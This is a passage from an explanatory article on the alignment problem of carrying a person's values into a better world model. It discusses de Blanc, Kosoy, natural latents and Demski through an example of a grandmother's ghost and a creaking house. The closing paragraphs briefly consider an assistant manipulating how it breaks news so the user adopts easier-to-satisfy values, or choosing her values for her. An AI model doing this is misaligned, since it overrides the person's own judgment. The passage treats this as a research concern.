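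One critic objected that such a translation could be too coarse. If a robot values positions 0 to 9 on a line by their number, and then finds that each is really ten positions, a simple map would make it indifferent between the ten positions within each old one. The probabilities in φ can reduce this problem. If the four places in the old corridor had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

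The example of the woman's house shows a more serious fault in de Blanc's method. In her old model, burning incense makes the ghost content, and a restless ghost makes the house creak. In the new one, the brazier dries the timbers, and damp timbers make the house creak. The two models are identical apart from the names. De Blanc requires the map between models to ignore names, so the map must match dry timbers with a content ghost. An assistant that used this map would keep the timbers dry and count the grandmother as happy.

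If the house had creaked at random, whatever the woman did, the new model would need only one state. Every action would then have the same translated utility, so the ghost would no longer affect the assistant's decisions. But the method always returns the best match it found, however poor, without reporting that no good match exists. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, notes that it would take too much computation for large models, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

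### Building the translation into every hypothesis

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposes to supply the translation in advance. In Kosoy's model, a person starts with a loose *ontological model*. It lists the states she cares about and gives each a reward, but only sets limits on how likely one state is to follow another. She then considers more detailed hypotheses about the world. Each must come with an *interpretation map*, ι, which assigns every state of the hypothesis to a state of the ontological model and respects those limits. The reward of a state *s* in hypothesis *h* is

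R*ₕ*(*s*) = R(ι*ₕ*(*s*)).

Because every hypothesis comes with its own interpretation, her values still apply whichever one turns out to be right.

Suppose the woman's ontological model has two states, a content ghost and a restless one. The model requires the ghost to be content at least 50% of the time after she burns incense and at most 50% of the time otherwise. According to the damp-timber hypothesis, the timbers are dry 90% of the time after she lights the brazier and 20% of the time otherwise. She can interpret dry timbers as a content ghost, because both figures are within the limits, but not as a restless one, because the ghost would then be content only 10% of the time after she burns incense.

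The ontological model can be too loose or too strict. If it set no limits, it would allow both interpretations. These predict the same observations but imply opposite choices about the brazier, so no evidence could show which was right. Kosoy leaves open what a learner can achieve in such cases. If the model instead required incense to work 95% of the time, it would allow no interpretation of the true account of the house.

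This ontological model also has no state for a world without ghosts, so under every hypothesis something in the house has to count as the grandmother's mood. The woman could add such a state, but she would first have to decide how much to value it and what would happen to the duties that depended on the ghost, and she does not know the answer to either question.

Kosoy agrees with Demski that the assistant should adopt the person's prior as well as her utility function. Kosoy argues that the assistant can still do better than she does, because it can observe and do things that she cannot, such as running programs on a computer.

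#### Rewards that nobody perceives

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Kosoy asked when an agent can learn to pursue something it does not perceive. Sometimes it cannot. For example, suppose an agent has two actions and sees the same thing whichever it takes. The first action is always right under one hypothesis, and the second is always right under another. The agent can choose the action it thinks is more likely to be right, but it can never learn whether that choice was correct.

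Kosoy's remedy is to attach rewards to *instrumental states*. Two situations are the same instrumental state if the agent could expect the same observations in both, whatever it did and for however long. Kosoy proves that if a reward function varies smoothly over these states, and assigns a gamble between them its average reward, the agent can carry out an experiment that gives an estimate of the reward that is right on average. Such a reward function is defined in every ontology, so it needs no translation.

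Kosoy's example is a donor in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa. The donor may never see the result, but someone could measure it. By contrast, nobody could measure the state of a Flying Spaghetti Monster if the world looked the same whatever that state was. The same is true of a ghost that left no trace, so its happiness could not affect the reward. If the ghost made the house creak, the reward could depend on its mood, but only through the mood's effect on what the agent might observe.

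This deals with the ghost, but it removes too much. Once the spacecraft is beyond the reach of any test, an engraved plaque and a bare one are the same instrumental state, so the theory cannot take into account the customer's wish for the engraved one. Kosoy describes a similar problem with a robot bodyguard that can save someone only by blocking a bullet and being destroyed. The robot will observe nothing afterwards, so the simplest version of the theory gives it no reason to prefer that the person survives. Kosoy considers allowing unobservable rewards, which would remove any guarantee that the agent will learn.

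### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for latent variables that are sure to have a counterpart in another model. In *The Plan*, an account of their research aims updated in 2025, they say they hope eventually to search an AI system's internal concepts for a good target and direct the system towards it. They focus on such concepts because they expect many other approaches to get stuck without them.

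A latent variable is *natural* for a set of observations if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** once you know the latent variable, each observation provides no further information about the others.
- **Redundancy:** each observation is enough by itself to determine the latent variable.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container very nearly meets both conditions. You can work it out from any reasonably large part of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one part by measuring those in a distant part.

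The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice wants to be certain that hers is a function of Bob's,

Λ_Alice = *f*(Λ_Bob),

whichever latent variable Bob happens to use. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be certain of this if and only if her latent variable is natural.

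The woman's house shows why. Let X₁ be whether the upstairs creaks on a given night and X₂ whether the downstairs does, and suppose that they always agree. The woman explains this by the mood of her grandmother's ghost, and the assistant by the humidity. If the creaking were still uncertain given the humidity, hearing one floor would provide further information about the other, which would violate mediation. So the humidity must determine whether the house creaks. If "the ghost is restless" just means "the house creaks", the humidity also determines the ghost's mood.

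Redundancy is necessary because mediation allows the assistant to use the upstairs noises themselves as its latent variable. The woman's variable is then a function of the assistant's only if the upstairs noises determine it. The same argument applies to the downstairs noises.

Now suppose the woman thinks her grandmother can also be sad without making a sound. She cannot tell from the noises whether a silent ghost is sad or content, so redundancy fails and the theorem no longer guarantees a translation. This seems right, because what carries over to the better model is only the pattern of noises that the ghost was supposed to explain, and the woman presumably cares about her grandmother for more than the noises.

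The conditions need not hold exactly. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with the same coin. If every bias was equally likely initially, knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first batch.

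But the theorem requires the agents' predictions to match exactly on the chosen observations. In 2024, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* showed that two agents' natural latents can differ greatly even when their predictions are almost the same. This makes the theorem harder to apply to the pointers problem, which arises because people's models predict badly. The woman and the assistant may agree about ordinary nights, but they would disagree about what would happen if she burned the incense without the heat or replaced the brazier with an electric heater.

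Many sets of observations have no natural latent. Where one exists, the theorem shows that a translation is possible but does not provide the translation. Wentworth and Lorell say that people and machines would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. In discussion with Demski, Wentworth accepted that the search for a counterpart will sometimes fail, as with ghosts. He hoped for a method that would report an error in those cases instead of returning a wrong answer. De Blanc's method does not report such errors.

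### Do the concepts people care about pass?

Temperature and coin tosses are easy cases. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, published in June 2026, criticises Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness, although discussions of human values are often about concepts like these. It proposes a standard list of concepts for testing the mathematics. The list starts with balls, oranges and a sealed volume of gas, continues with dogs in general and one dog called Fido, and ends with monogamy and consciousness. It leaves the calculations for later posts.

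Readers suggested harder items, including unicorns, magic, sin and divinities. One suggested honesty, and wondered whether it makes sense only between parties who communicate. People who set ant traps deceive the ants, but few would call them dishonest. If a far more capable AI system were to people as people are to ants, its concept of honesty might not cover what it told them. Another reader suspected that "chair" would fail to carry over, because stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Concepts that depend on a purpose may be less likely to carry over to a mind with other purposes, and many things people value are probably like this.

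A follow-up, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, adds that natural latents are hard to find because the conditions are strict, and that any latent variable belongs to a particular environment. Aliens landing on Earth might not have our concepts until they had looked around. Language models' environment also differs from ours, since they have mostly observed text. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that if AI systems are converging on shared concepts, they are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it, which may differ from the world as it is.

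Ghosts appear in a great deal of human writing, so a language model could easily share the woman's concept of a ghost and predict what she would say about her grandmother. That would be excellent evidence of what she meant, but it wouldn't show that anything in the house matched her concept. Few people are working on these questions. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* puts the field at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers, and also lists condensation, a separate theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat.

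### Does the person find out what she wants, or decide?

Demski doubts that any general method of matching models should settle the matter, because people have preferences about how to handle a mismatch. Demski suggests that an assistant should use models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about. Someone might trust an eminent psychiatrist to judge how depressed they are better than they can themselves, even if they can't understand the psychiatrist's theory of depression. They could trust an AI system in the same way.

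This works well for depression, where patients and doctors can agree on signs of recovery, but it helps less with the ghost. While the woman believes in her grandmother's ghost, she might think a medium tracks its moods best and want the assistant to consult one. Once she stops believing in the ghost, there are no moods left to track.

She could react to the news in at least three ways.

| How she reacts | Honesty and hard work | The shrine |
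|---|---|---|
| She gives up whatever depended on the ghost | She keeps them only if she has other reasons | She puts it away |
| She keeps her duties and finds new reasons for them | She keeps them | She keeps it only if she finds a reason to |
| She takes "pleasing my grandmother" to mean honouring her memory | She keeps them | She keeps it |

Demski grants that her beliefs already determine, more or less, how she would respond to any given piece of news, and that a good enough model of her could predict which of these she would choose. If she would be content with her own response, Demski says, the assistant can simply act on it. But if the ghost had been at the centre of her morality, she might fear that her first reaction came from shock, and want time and help to think it through. *Ontological Crisis*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, describes people in this position as having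 to reconstruct their preferences to fit their new view of the world.

Her past behaviour will not settle the question. One reader pointed out that someone who burns incense for the ghosts may also do it because the neighbours do, or because it smells nice, and learning that there are no ghosts would affect each of these motives differently. The same reader doubted that people have a single true set of values. Just as there is no one true fraction for π, since 22/7 is easier to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, there may be many reasonable accounts of what a person values.

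Whether there is a fact about what she wanted probably depends on how stable her answer is. If she would reach the same view whoever broke the news to her, and in whatever order she considered the arguments, it is reasonable to say she wanted this all along, and an assistant could in principle work it out. If a talk with a priest would lead her to one view and a talk with a physicist to another, the assistant can predict only what each conversation would do to her. She then has to decide, and an assistant that picked an answer for her would replace her values with its own choice. Nobody has measured how often people's answers are stable in this sense.

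The assistant may also be the one who tells her that her grandmother's ghost does not exist. If training rewards it for satisfying her, it has an incentive to tell her in whatever way leads her to the values that are easiest to satisfy. Demski considers a rule against this, under which the system always serves the person as she is at that moment and so gains nothing by changing her. But at that moment she still wants the ghost to be content. Until she decides how to react, the assistant could at least keep the brazier lit, which takes little effort and leaves all three reactions open to her.
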